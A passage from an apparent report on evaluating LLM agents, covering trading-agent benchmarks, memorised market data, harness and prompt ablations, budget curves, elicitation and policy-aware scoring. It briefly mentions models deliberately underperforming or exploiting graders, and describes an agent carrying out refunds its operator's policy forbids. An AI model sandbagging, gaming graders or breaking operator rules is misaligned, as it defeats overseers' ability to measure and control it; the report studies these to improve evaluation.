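A year gives only one return but many trades, so Wang also scored 9,101 individual purchases and sales. For each trade, a program kept the day and the direction but replaced the share with a random one from the same sector, repeating this 1,000 times per run. An unskilled run should rank at the 50th percentile of its random versions on average, and the agents' runs averaged the 54th. Luck alone would put four or five runs above the 95th percentile and as many below the 5th. Seven runs ranked above the 95th and six below the 5th.

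The agents' sales were slightly harmful. The shares they sold beat SPY by 0.32% over the next five days, so the agents tended to sell just before a recovery.

To find out what the agents traded on, Wang compared their purchases with the information in each prompt. All five models that traded regularly preferred shares with positive news, but the benchmark's news score had a correlation of only 0.004 with the return over the next five days. Removing the headlines changed the agents' return by an average of −0.3 points over 18 pairs of runs, with an interval from −3.4 to +2.7.

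The benchmark's rules might have hidden some skill, as a ban on short sales often does for fund managers. Wang checked this by lifting the ban for three models in a smaller market of nine shares and index funds. Short selling raised returns by 9.0 points in 2022 and lowered them by 14.4 in 2020, when the agents sold short after the crash and lost money as prices rebounded. Alpha stayed negative in all but one setting. A margin account allowed positions worth up to twice the agent's money, but no model borrowed. The bans on short selling and borrowing therefore probably did not keep these agents from showing skill.

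### Memory of past markets

A language model may remember from its training data which shares rose, so it can look skilled in a replay of past trading even if it cannot forecast. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. The correlation between its answers and the real movements was 0.69. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, which could have been chance. The correlation for 2022 was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.06 for the small Llama model.

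This memory did not help GPT-5.6 Luna much as a trader. The model forecast no better when it was given the real names along with the data. Across all models, Wang compared 43 pairs of runs with and without real names and dates. Agents had more market exposure in 38 pairs when they saw the names and dates, but their returns were only 1.3 points higher on average and their stock picking did not improve.

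To isolate the effect of memory, Zhu and colleagues gave Step-3.5-Flash a list of shares without prices. The model traded and lost a little money when it saw real share codes, but kept everything in cash when aliases replaced them. In runs that included prices, it justified buying the distiller Kweichow Moutai by calling it a "liquor leader", although nothing in the data identified the company's business. To check that the aliases worked, Zhu and colleagues asked ten models to identify the hidden shares. With five guesses per share, the best model was right only 10.2% of the time.

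Other tests have found larger effects. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites *Profit Mirage*, a study in which trading agents' Sharpe ratios (return above cash divided by volatility) fell by 51 to 62% once the test moved past the end of the training data. Memory may not explain the whole drop, because the later market may also have been harder. Comparing runs with company names shown and hidden over the same dates avoids this problem, but only if the model can't recognise a company from its price pattern.

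Memory is a particular concern in long backtests. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations* (2026) reports that eight of the bank's agents beat both a 60/40 mix of shares and bonds and the bank's own rules-based model. 李's *AI基金经理更厉害？* reports that the simulation covered 20 years and that the best agent beat the 60/40 mix by 0.7 points a year. Any current language model would have read about most of those 20 years. The bank warned against treating these results as evidence of a lasting ability to beat the market.

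### What one cash rule changes

Wang also tested how instructions affect the agents. In a pilot study, three models traded the nine shares and index funds in all three periods, once with the standard prompt and once with four added rules:

- Put no more than 25% of the money in one share.
- Keep at least 30% in cash when market indicators are uncertain or suggest that investors are avoiding risk.
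- Sell any share that falls 8% below its purchase price.
- Prefer shares that trade above their 200-day average.

The rules raised the return by 7.3 points on average and helped in eight of nine pairs. A builder might conclude that the new prompt had made the agent a better investor. To find out where the gain came from, Wang split it into the effects of average exposure, timing and selection. A simplified version of the split uses wₜ for the proportion of money invested on day t, w̄ for its average over the period, mₜ for the market's return and sₜ for the return of the shares the agent held. Leaving out interest on cash, the agent's daily returns add up to

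Σ wₜsₜ = w̄ Σ mₜ + Σ (wₜ − w̄)mₜ + Σ wₜ(sₜ − mₜ)

The term w̄ Σ mₜ is what the agent would have earned by investing the same proportion in the market every day. The term with (wₜ − w̄) measures timing, and is positive if the agent invested more on days when the market did well. The term with (sₜ − mₜ) measures selection. Subtracting each term for a run without the rule from the same term for a run with it splits the rule's effect into these three parts.

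In the pilot, the four rules added 9.0 points to the sum of daily returns. Average exposure contributed 4.6 points, timing 3.7 and selection 1.0, while trades at the opening subtracted 0.3. More than 90% of the gain came from how much the agents invested and when. In 2022, the rules cut the average amount invested from 44% to 19%, which explains that year's entire gain.

An invented example shows why the same rule can help in one year and hurt in another. Suppose an agent without the rule keeps 60% of its money in the market. With the rule, it invests 50% in the first half of the year and, after the market has fallen, 20% in the second half. It earns the market's return on whatever it invests, so selection is zero:

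| In points | Steady fall | Crash and rebound |
|---|---|---|
| Market, first half | −10 | −30 |
| Market, second half | −10 | +50 |
| Agent without the rule | −12 | +12 |
| Agent with the rule | −7 | −5 |
| Effect of the rule | +5 | −17 |
| – from average exposure | +5 | −5 |
| – from timing | 0 | −12 |

The agent behaves identically in both years. It gains by investing less during the steady fall, but in the other year it is mostly in cash when the rebound comes. The agents in Wang's main study did something similar in 2020 without any such rule. They had 69% of their money invested at the market's peak in February, 14% at the low in March and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

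Because the pilot changed four rules at once, Wang tested them separately in a second study with GPT-5.6 Luna. It used two seeds in each of the three periods, which gave six pairs of runs for each prompt. Two more prompts required a fixed amount of cash at all times:

| Change, in points | Amount invested | Largest fall from a peak | Return | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four rules | −28.1 | −8.0 | −7.5 | −3.4 |
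| 30% cash in uncertain or risky markets | −30.3 | −9.4 | −5.6 | −1.1 |
| Sell after an 8% loss | −10.4 | −5.0 | −4.9 | −5.8 |
| At most 25% in one share | −7.6 | −3.0 | −8.1 | −5.2 |
| Prefer shares above their 200-day average | −3.8 | −2.3 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| 30% cash at all times | −36.7 | −12.7 | −4.2 | −1.5 |
| 50% cash at all times | −49.6 | −18.4 | +0.1 | −0.5 |

In all six pairs, the conditional cash rule substantially reduced the amount invested, by an average of 30.3 points. On its own, it reduced investment about as much as all four rules together. A plain order to hold cash had a similar effect, though it required no judgement about the market. The 30% and 50% cash floors raised returns by 11.9 and 24.3 points in 2022 and lowered them by 21.4 and 24.8 points in 2020. The four rules together raised returns by 12.6 points in 2022 and lowered them by 25.5 points in 2020.

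None of the changes in return over the three periods was distinguishable from zero. The same four rules raised the return by 7.3 points in the pilot and lowered it by 7.5 in the second study, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of the rules' effect on return. The reduction in the amount invested was much more consistent than the change in return. No rule in the second study improved selection.

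A builder who sees only returns can't separate these effects. After a year like 2022, the prompt with a 50% cash floor would look like a large improvement, and the builder might credit the agent with better judgement. An agent that stayed fully invested and picked better shares could have produced the same gain, but the two agents would behave very differently in the next rally. The builder can tell them apart by recording the proportion invested each day. Under the rule fund analysts use, whoever wrote the cash floor is responsible for its gains and losses, and the agent gets credit only for following it.

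Agents can follow an operator's rule without acting on their own analysis. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez Lira) describes simulated markets in which models followed their instructions even when doing so lost money. But *CLQT* (Qu and Chen, 2026) found that agents' portfolios systematically departed from the analysis the agents had just written, in both live trading and backtests. A transfer coefficient calculated from an agent's written forecasts could therefore be misleading.

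### Limits, sliders and lists

The prompt is only one way an operator influences the result. *OpenPM* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) converts a client's wishes into numerical limits and enforces them in code. A "balanced" mandate, for example, allows at most 20 companies and at most 10% of the money in any one of them. Several AI analysts first score a pool of S&P 500 shares. Another model, the constructor, proposes a portfolio, and ordinary software then cuts any holding that breaks a limit.

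To isolate the constructor, Cai and colleagues gave the same saved analyst scores to five different models. Their main reference divided the money equally among the highest-scoring shares under the same limits, so it is a feasible reference for the constructor alone. With scores from GPT-5 and a pool of 50 shares, four of the five constructors beat this reference by 1.1 to 5.3 points, but none did with scores from DeepSeek-V3.2. Cai and colleagues conclude that the analysts matter more than the constructor. But the portfolios all started on the same day and ran for two months, and the comparison uses raw returns, so a lead may still reflect exposure to a style that happened to do well.

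The mandate's limits seem to have affected the portfolios, although Cai and colleagues infer that they did not, since no constructor proposed a portfolio that broke the mandate. In 24 of the 90 portfolios, the largest holding was exactly 10%, the limit the constructors had been told about, and without it they might well have chosen larger holdings. The same difficulty arises when a fund manager's forecasts already reflect the mandate.

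The software capped holdings in shares that are hard to trade, a limit that the models could not see clearly. This cap changed 37 of the 90 portfolios, 33 of which were proposed by Qwen3-Max or GPT-4o-mini. Someone who compared only the final portfolios with the written mandate would have attributed these changes to the models. OpenPM can separate the models' choices from the software's changes because it keeps each proposal as well as the portfolio that was actually traded.

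*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed record of agents in everyday use. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues work for the lab that built the two platforms they studied. On DX Terminal Pro, users gave 3,505 agents real cryptocurrency to trade for 21 days. On its successor, DXAP, users created more than 500 agents, which traded futures mostly with simulated money. On both platforms, users set five sliders, including one for risk and one for trading frequency, and could also describe a strategy in words.

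On DXAP, each step up on the risk slider was associated with about 0.4 more leverage (the size of a position relative to the money put up for it). When users named a leverage in their text, the agents followed it closely. Median leverage was 5 in both calm and volatile markets. Of the 205 positions that the exchange closed by force because of losses, 128 came from agents that followed a momentum strategy with the frequency slider at its maximum, although these agents held about 11% of all positions. Momentum agents with a lower frequency setting had no forced closures in 411 positions. Users chose their own settings, so those who chose the riskiest combination may have differed in other ways.

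The clearest causal evidence comes from a list on the agents' screen that showed the three shares or coins that had risen most. Agents bought the third-ranked one about 1.75 times as often as the fourth-ranked one, which was not on the list but was otherwise in a similar market position. An analyst who treated these purchases as the model's own choices would partly be measuring the design of the list.

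Even a complete record of a user's instructions may not show which one the agent followed. On DX Terminal Pro, the frequency slider restrained agents whose users wrote insistent text asking for more trades, but on DXAP the text often overrode the slider. One agent opened 31 of 32 positions under a strategy that had been deleted, and cited it three weeks later. To attribute a trade correctly, an evaluator needs to know what text the model received when it made the trade, because the user's current settings may be different.

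Neither platform's agents showed any ability to predict prices. Over four days in August, DXAP agents made money on 41% of their completed trades, while a sample of ordinary traders on the same exchange made money on 50%.

### Stronger models and better information

These results don't show whether the best current agents can pick shares. rta-bench-1 used small and mid-size models that answered once per decision, without tools, long memory or private data, and the three Claude models were run with only one seed per period. The prompt studies were smaller still. KTD-Fin used larger models and gave them tools, but only for price data. None of these studies tested the strongest models available in late 2026.

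The closest result comes from Barton and colleagues, who replayed 416 recorded situations with Claude Fable 5 and two Qwen3.7 models and measured how far each model's choices fell short of the best achievable result. The models' average shortfalls differed by about a hundredth of a percentage point. When the models had to choose a trade, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice between repeated runs in 35% of situations, compared with 90 to 95% for the Qwen models. It did not earn more despite being more consistent, and it cost about 25 times as much as the cheaper Qwen model. However, every model worked from the same saved information, so the test could not show whether a model would have done better by looking for better evidence.

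Better information might matter more than choosing better among the same facts. In OpenPM, most constructors gained an advantage from stronger analysts but not from weaker ones. Wang likewise treats an agent with proprietary data or a proven signal as a different kind of system, which the benchmark could score but has not.

Testing a new model soon after its release is also difficult because there are few suitable market periods to test it on. Repeated runs over 2022 average out the randomness in the model's answers, but they all face the same market, so separating skill from a lucky match with that market requires more periods. The model may remember periods covered by its training data, and only a few months of later data are available.

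## Which experiments separate the model from its harness, budget and instructions?

An evaluator can test the online shop's agent by resetting the order database to Monday morning, sending in the same 100 tickets and changing only one thing, such as the refund rule. Evaluators need this kind of comparison because a claim about capability is a claim about what the agent would do under other constraints. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI, a capability claim that leaves out how the researchers prompted and equipped the model is only a claim about one test configuration.

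Comparing two finished products doesn't separate the model from its harness, budget and instructions, because the products differ in many ways at once. Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak (2026), in *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems*, gave the same 100 prompts to two agent systems. OpenClaw fully completed 31% of the tasks and NanoBot 25%, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −3 to +15 points. Even with a clear lead, a developer would not have known which component to copy, and the paper accordingly doesn't credit any single one.

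### A plan against shuffled words

In an ablation, the evaluator removes or changes one component and leaves the others alone. Changing only one thing is hard. If a developer adds a written plan to the prompt and the agent does better, the improvement may come from the plan's advice or from the longer prompt. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) separated the two effects with a sham plan, much as a drug trial uses a placebo.

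Their main experiment used retail tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-Bench, in which agents handle orders and returns for simulated customers. In one condition, the agent received a plan written in advance for that task. In the other, it received words from the shop's policy in random order, with the same word count and the same packaging. Zhang and colleagues paired the runs by model, task and repetition and averaged the differences:

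effect = (1/n) Σ (Y_plan − Y_sham)

where Y is 1 if the run passed the benchmark's hidden check and 0 if it failed. Over 265 pairs, from four models and 23 tasks, the real plan raised the success rate by 7.17 percentage points, with a 90% interval from 1.15 to 13.36. The shuffled words did slightly better than no plan at all, by 1.89 points, so there is no sign that they confused the agents and made the real plan look good by comparison.

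The gain was 13.0 points on the more complex tasks and 2.1 on the simpler ones. It also varied by model. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen-Turbo each gained about 13 points, while Kimi lost about one, even though Kimi and Qwen had been about equally successful without a plan. If either DeepSeek or Qwen is left out, the interval for the average gain includes zero. The experiment is therefore better evidence that plans help some models than that they add 7 points in general.

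Nobody recorded what information the writer of the supplied plans had. If the writer had seen the correct solutions, the plans may have given away part of the answer, and an ordinary planner could not have written them. When the models wrote their own plans, Qwen beat the sham by 17 points. The other three did somewhat worse with their own plans than with the supplied ones, but the differences could be due to chance.

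Zhang and colleagues also tested a checker, which is a second call to the same model after the agent has finished. It reads at most the last eight messages and accepts or rejects the result. It rejected 83 of 137 wrong results (61%) and 16 of 92 right ones (17%). The checker can't make the agent better at the job, because any refund or cancellation has already gone through. But it cut the share of runs that ended in an accepted error from 57.2% to 21.0%, for less than one cent per run. An evaluator who counted only accepted errors might conclude that the agent had become far more competent, even though the share of successful runs was almost unchanged.

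Zhang and colleagues find that the plan is worth more than the checker when accepted errors cost little, and less when they cost a lot. They add the value of extra successes and avoided errors, then subtract the running cost. However, they count a correct result as a success even if the checker withholds it. This happened in 16 of 229 runs (7%), about as many as the successes the plan added. A shop whose staff have to redo those cases by hand would need to subtract them from the checker's value.

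### When the parts don't add up

An ablation gives the effect of one component with everything else as it was. The effect may be different in other company. Suppose that two models try the same tasks with and without a search tool:

| Success rate | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 50% |
| Model B | 30% | 90% |

Model A scores 20 points without the tool and 50 with it, while model B scores 30 without it and 90 with it. A team that switches from A to B and adds the tool therefore gains 70 points. If it changes the model first, the better model adds 10 points and the tool 60. If it adds the tool first, the tool adds 30 points and the better model 40. Both accounts are correct. They differ because model B and the tool together add 30 points beyond their separate gains (90 − 50 − 30 + 20), and this interaction is counted with whichever change comes second. Fund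 analysts face the same problem when a manager's weights and share picks both differ from the benchmark's.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages each component's contribution over all the orders in which the team could add them:

model = (10 + 40) / 2 = 25 points

tool = (60 + 30) / 2 = 45 points

With two components, the Shapley value splits the interaction equally, which CFA Institute's draft guide tells investment firms not to do. The argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule with all four properties listed in *AgentSHAP* (2025), a method for scoring an agent's tools. The shares add up to the total, components that contribute equally get equal shares, a component that never changes anything gets nothing, and the shares from two separate games can be added together.

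These properties make the division consistent, but the 25 points is an average and doesn't predict what either team would gain. Switching to model B adds 10 points for a team without the tool and 40 for a team with it. The average would also change with a different tool or comparison model, so it isn't a property of model B. A team deciding whether to pay for the better model needs the figure for its own harness. The average is more useful as a summary when there are many components and no natural order.

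*More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested a small model with all 32 combinations of five harness components: tool use, memory, planning, structured reasoning and reflection. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model answered 22% of questions correctly with tools alone, 43% with tools, reasoning and reflection, and only 24% with all five components. Planning had a Shapley value of −5.7 points, so adding it lowered accuracy on average. The model answered only 100 questions with each combination, so it is uncertain which combination is best, but the drop from 43% to 24% is unlikely to be due to chance. A developer who had tested only the full harness might have blamed the model for the low score.

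The meaning of a Shapley value also depends on the quantity it divides. *AgentSHAP* divides the similarity between the agent's answer with some tools and its answer with all of them. A tool that supplied a wrong fact could get the largest share if it shaped the answer more than any other tool did.

### Crossing models with harnesses

Evaluators run several models in several harnesses to measure how models and harnesses interact. If every model runs in every harness equally often, the variation in scores can be divided into parts that don't overlap. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of medical tasks, divides it into a model effect, a harness effect, their interaction and the variation between repeated runs. A model's effect is its average score across all harnesses minus the overall average, and a harness's effect is calculated the same way.

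In the example with the search tool, the overall average is 47.5%. Model B averages 60% and model A 35%, a difference of 25 points. The average is 70% with the tool and 25% without it, a difference of 45 points. These differences equal the two Shapley values found earlier. Squaring the effects attributes 22% of the variation to the model, 70% to the tool and 8% to their interaction. *MedicalHarness* adds the interaction to the harness's share, which here would make it 78%. Adding it to the model's share would be just as valid.

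Few published results allow this kind of analysis. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) covers nine models and nine agent benchmarks. It found that earlier work had tested four or more of those models in the same harness on only two of the benchmarks. Its own evaluation took 21,730 runs and cost about $40,000.

On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, Claude models did better in the Browser-Use harness and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct. An evaluator who used only one harness would have favoured one company's models. The choice also affected cost. Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use cost $1,577 and GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171, for scores two points apart. On two other benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues compared a harness built for the task with a general-purpose one. The specialised harness scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12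 on a set of software tasks, though the general-purpose one was usually cheaper.

Even this leaderboard is only partly crossed, since six of its nine benchmarks have results from a single harness. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) explains that if a harness appears on only one benchmark, nobody can tell whether it is good in general or merely suits that benchmark. The paper's own analysis works because one harness spans eight benchmarks and links the others.

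Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, measured how much these gaps matter. Bulut took public results from two coding benchmarks and fitted a model of the kind that exam boards use to separate students' ability from the difficulty of questions:

log(p / (1 − p)) = model + harness + pair − difficulty

Here p is the chance that an agent solves a task, and the pair term is what remains after the separate effects of the model and the harness. It includes the interaction between them, as well as differences between runs with the same labels.

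| Share of the variation in ability | Model | Harness | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 runs where models and harnesses cross | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 runs | 88% | 8% | 4% |

The harness's 38% share in the top row is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one harness. For those runs, the split between model and harness comes mostly from the assumptions of the statistical method. The harness's share falls to 14% when the data include only models run in more than one harness and harnesses run with more than one model. That leaves only ten models and ten harnesses, so the interval is wide, from 2% to 39%. The data clearly show that a model's ability and a harness's ability don't simply add up. One company's harness gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its best result, 53%, but gave GPT-4o one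 of its worst, 26%, although GPT-4o reached 38 to 39% in two other harnesses.

Whether there is an interaction can depend on the scale. In the invented example, the tool raises model A's odds of success from 1:4 to 1:1, a factor of four. The same factor would raise model B's odds from 3:7 to 12:7, a success rate of 63%. That would be no interaction on Bulut's scale, but an interaction of about 3 percentage points when measured in percentages. Model B's 90% in the example is an interaction on both scales.

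The shares in the table depend on which agents enter the leaderboard, so they do not show that the harness hardly matters. Ibbotson and Kaplan's figure for policy likewise depended on how active the fund managers were. Models improved enormously over the period of the SWE-bench runs, October 2023 to September 2026, which raises the model's share. Teams also submit harnesses they have already made to work, so the worst ones never appear. Because the teams chose which model to pair with which harness, Bulut does not interpret any of the effects as causal.

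The harness can also have a small effect on average but a large effect in particular cases. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) crossed six models with four harnesses and four safety benchmarks, producing 60,112 graded results. The harness alone accounted for about 0.5% of the variation, and its interaction with the benchmark accounted for 1.5%. But on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, changing the harness moved one DeepSeek model's score by up to 47.5 points.

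*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) held more things fixed than most studies. It compared single agents with teams of agents in 260 configurations, all with the same tools, prompts and amount of computing. Compared with a single agent, a team did up to 81% better on financial analysis, which is easy to divide into parts, and up to 70% worse on planning tasks where each step depends on the one before. Each team had to share its token budget among its members and use some of it for messages. If each member had received a full budget, the comparison would have mixed the benefit of teamwork with the benefit of more computing.

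### Score as a function of budget

A budget can take any value, so a single comparison of "low" and "high" may miss most of its effect. METR, in a note from July 2026, treats an agent's score as a function s(x) of the amount spent, x, which may be money, tokens or time. Two patterns are common:

log-linear growth: s(x) = a + b log₁₀ x

power-law growth: s(x) = c xᵏ

Under log-linear growth, each tenfold increase in spending adds the same number of points, b. Under a power law, it multiplies the score by the same factor, 10ᵏ. The exponent k is called the elasticity, and 1% more spending raises the score by about k%. Suppose that two agents try to speed up a program, and that each makes it 10 times faster for $1 and 20 times faster for $10:

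| Speed-up | $1 | $10 | $100 | $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear agent (b = 10) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Power-law agent (k = 0.30) | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |

An evaluator with a budget of $10 would conclude that the agents are equal, even though one is twice as good with $1,000. Success rates can't exceed 100%, so they can't follow either pattern indefinitely.

If the curve flattens early, the score at one reasonable budget is enough. If it keeps rising, METR considers that score unsatisfactory, and evaluators can also report the slope or elasticity. They can also compare the agent with people using METR's "expenditure horizon", the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as a human with the same budget. METR thinks that on most tasks today, agents do better than people at small budgets but worse at large ones.

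The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured many such curves. Its *More compute, more capability* reports that agents solved about 8% of AISI's cybersecurity tasks only after the budget reached 10 million tokens or more. The tokens an agent needs rise with the time a skilled person would take, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. This distorts a popular measure called the time horizon, which here means the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimate for the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more than older ones, so progress over the past year looked about 60% faster at the larger budget.

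Letting a model reason more before it acts doesn't always improve its accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues compared low and high reasoning settings, and the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 cases.

An evaluator can draw the curve by letting an agent run for a long time and noting its score along the way, or by starting separate runs with different limits. METR warns that the two methods agree only if the agent doesn't plan ahead, because someone who expects to work for a week approaches a job differently from someone who has a day. METR recommends telling agents and people their budget and how the evaluator will score them.

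### Reading the logs

All these experiments compare scores, which don't show why a run failed. A run's log, which records each message, tool call and result, often does. Kirgis and colleagues used logs to check τ-Bench Airline, a customer service test with 50 tasks. They looked for tasks that almost no agent passed, and for tasks that the more capable agents failed relatively more often, which should seldom happen on a fair test. They used these cases to write instructions for two language models. The models read each task's prompt, log and official answer, without being told how the benchmark had graded the run, and judged whether the agent deserved to pass. The researchers checked the flagged tasks by hand.

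Half of the tasks were faulty. In nine, the official answer contradicted the policy the agent had to follow. In eight, the instructions for the simulated customer were ambiguous, and in another eight the database or the grading was wrong. Without these 25 tasks, the average rate at which 13 agents passed a task five times in a row rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The agents must therefore have averaged 1.6% on the faulty tasks, since (1.6 + 40.0) / 2 = 20.8. An agent that followed the airline's policy correctly would have failed many of them.

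The agents might not score 40.0% on a repaired benchmark, because the faulty tasks could be harder than the others even after repair. The search also started from tasks that agents failed, so it was better suited to finding faults that lower scores than faults that raise them.

Kirgis and colleagues collected similar cases from other evaluators. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, caused a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In some benchmarks, tool-use errors accounted for more than half of the failed tasks, and supplying a missing tool often improved performance by over 10%.

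Instructions can also conflict. The instructions in the AssistantBench benchmark were for agents to return a blank if they could not find an answer, but the harness's instructions were to return an answer and mark it "false". Kapoor and colleagues found in the logs that some models then submitted their explanation for not answering as the answer. They also found in the logs that a harness supplied with τ-Bench included actual test questions among its worked examples, which could inflate scores, so they discarded the results from that harness.

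Logs are weaker evidence about causes than experiments are. On three benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found that agents that checked their work were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed. Checking may have helped, or agents may find it easier to check their work on tasks they can do. In roughly 40% of failed runs, the agent had met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file, but some of those runs would have failed anyway. To find out how many, an evaluator has to remove the obstacle and run the tasks again. Logs are useful for choosing which ablation to run next.

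### Why a failed test gives only a lower bound

Some constraints come from the evaluator's choices, such as a clumsy prompt or a small budget. Elicitation is the effort to remove these constraints so that a model shows its full capability. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* explains that evaluators looking for dangerous capabilities need to know the upper limit of what people could do with a model, and that weak elicitation makes them underestimate it. NAAIMES (2026), an international network's guidance for outside evaluators, includes elicitation experiments as a step in an evaluation.

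A model's capability is at least the highest success rate it would reach with any setup that someone could use, where a setup is a combination of prompt, tools, budget and harness. Apart from random variation, no tested setup gives a rate above that maximum. A failed test therefore shows only that the model failed with one setup, and a better one might succeed. A success is more informative, provided that the model didn't find the answer online or exploit the grader. The lower bound can be far too low if the model underperforms on purpose.

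Recent results show that such bounds can be loose. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2025 and early 2026 on five benchmarks, using the same simple harness for all of them. It gave the models more tokens than usual and let them submit up to 999 answers per run.

| Benchmark | Usual and extended budget, in tokens | Gain from the larger budget, in points | Gain from first to best submission, in points |
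|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million, 10 million | +11.7 | +6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000, 5 million | +11.9 | +17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million, 10 million | +1.3 | +10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million, 30 million | +0.3 | +14.4 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000, 10 million | +0.3 | +14.2 |

The two gains overlap, so adding them would be wrong. HealthBench shows why one kind of elicitation isn't enough. An evaluator who gave the models hundreds of times more tokens would have seen almost no change and might have concluded that they had reached their limit. But allowing a few more submissions raised the success rate by 14 points.

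These figures have several limitations. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks, and the gain there varied widely between models. McFadyen and colleagues took the scores for the usual budget from the early part of long runs, but by METR's argument, a model that had known about a tighter limit might have worked differently. A run also counted as a success if any of its submissions was right. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, so a user who received only the last answer would not have got the full benefit.

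Such gaps seem to be growing in cybersecurity. AISI, working with the security company Irregular, found that since November 2025 new models have productively used 10 to 50 times more tokens than typical tests allow, and have solved some tasks no model had solved before.

An evaluator can also give a model too much help. In half of the runs by McFadyen and colleagues, the harness gave the model feedback on whether each submission was correct. With this feedback, repeated submissions added 25.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 9.3 when the model had to judge its own answers. Whether the larger gain counts as the model's capability depends on how the model will be used. An attacker can see whether a break-in worked, so feedback is realistic in a cybersecurity test, but a patient who asks a medical question can't tell the model which answer is right. The handwritten plans in the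 retail experiment raise the same problem, since part of the success may be due to whoever wrote them.

Searching for the best setup can also reward luck, as with the lucky fund manager. If an evaluator tries 20 prompts, each on a fresh batch of 100 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 50% with every prompt, each score has a standard error of 5 points and the best of the 20 will be about 59% on average. Reporting that score as a lower bound would overstate the model's success rate. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of tasks and measuring the score on another.

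## How should an agent be scored when the rules forbid what would succeed?

Elicitation removes constraints to find out what a model can do. But operators keep many constraints on purpose and want an agent that works well within them. A score that counts only finished tasks rewards agents for breaking those rules.

Suppose 100 customers write to the online shop, and its policy forbids what 20 of them want, such as a refund on day 40. The refund tool doesn't check dates, so compliance depends on the agent. Agent A completes 70 of the 80 permitted requests and declines all 20 forbidden ones. Agent B completes 65 permitted requests and 18 forbidden ones, and declines the other two forbidden requests.

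B has the higher raw completion score, 83 to 70. But an agent that follows the policy can score at most 80, so 80 is the feasible reference. Counting only completions the policy allows, A scores 70/80 = 87.5% and B scores 65/80 = 81.3%. B also broke the policy in 90% of the forbidden cases, and A in none.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent that does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests completed, out of 100 | 70 | 83 | 0 |
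| Share of the 80 permitted requests completed | 87.5% | 81.3% | 0% |
| Share of the 20 forbidden requests carried out | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Correct outcomes, counting refusals, out of 100 | 90 | 67 | 20 |

The bottom row counts declining a forbidden request as a success, as some benchmarks do. It ranks A above B, but it gives 20 points to an agent that never replies. It also hides the violations, because an agent that obeyed every rule but completed only 47 permitted requests would also score 67. The two middle rows distinguish these cases.

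### The best permitted result and the price of a rule

Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, define the allowed actions in a situation s as

H(s) = {a in A(s) : a satisfies every rule in force}

where A(s) contains everything the agent could do there. A strategy tells the agent what to do in each situation. (Computer scientists call this a policy, a word that here means the operator's written rules.) Let V(π) be the expected value of the results under strategy π. V\* is the highest value that any strategy can achieve, and V_H is the highest value for strategies that always choose from H(s). Then

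regret = V_H − V(π)

price of the rule = V\* − V_H

V\* can't be lower than V_H, because every permitted strategy is also available to an unrestricted agent. If each request is worth one point and the best unrestricted agent could complete all 100, then V\* is 100 and V_H is 80. Agent A falls 30 points short of V\*. The shop is responsible for 20 of those points because of its rule, and the agent is responsible for the other 10, which are its regret. The effect of the client's ban on technology shares was separated from the effect of the manager's stock picking in the same way.

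Agent B's regret would be 80 − 83 = −3, and a negative regret shows that the agent left the allowed set. The evaluator can give forbidden completions no credit, which makes B's regret 15, and report the violations separately. Or it can subtract a penalty c for each violation. B then scores 83 − 18c and beats A only if c is below 13/18, or about 0.72 of a completed request. Scoring by raw completion sets c to zero, so a forbidden refund counts as much as a permitted one.

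How much the rule lowers V depends on what V measures. The shop presumably bans late refunds because they lose money. If V measured the shop's profit instead of completed requests, an unrestricted agent trying to maximize profit might refuse those refunds anyway, in which case the rule would not lower V.

V_H also has to be the best result over the whole conversation, because a rule can block one route to the customer's goal and leave another open. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an airline that doesn't allow changes to a basic economy ticket, so the agent has to reject the change and offer to cancel the booking and make a new one. An evaluator who labelled the request "forbidden" would overstate how much the rule lowers the best possible result and give full marks to an agent that only refused the change.

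### Scoring the final database

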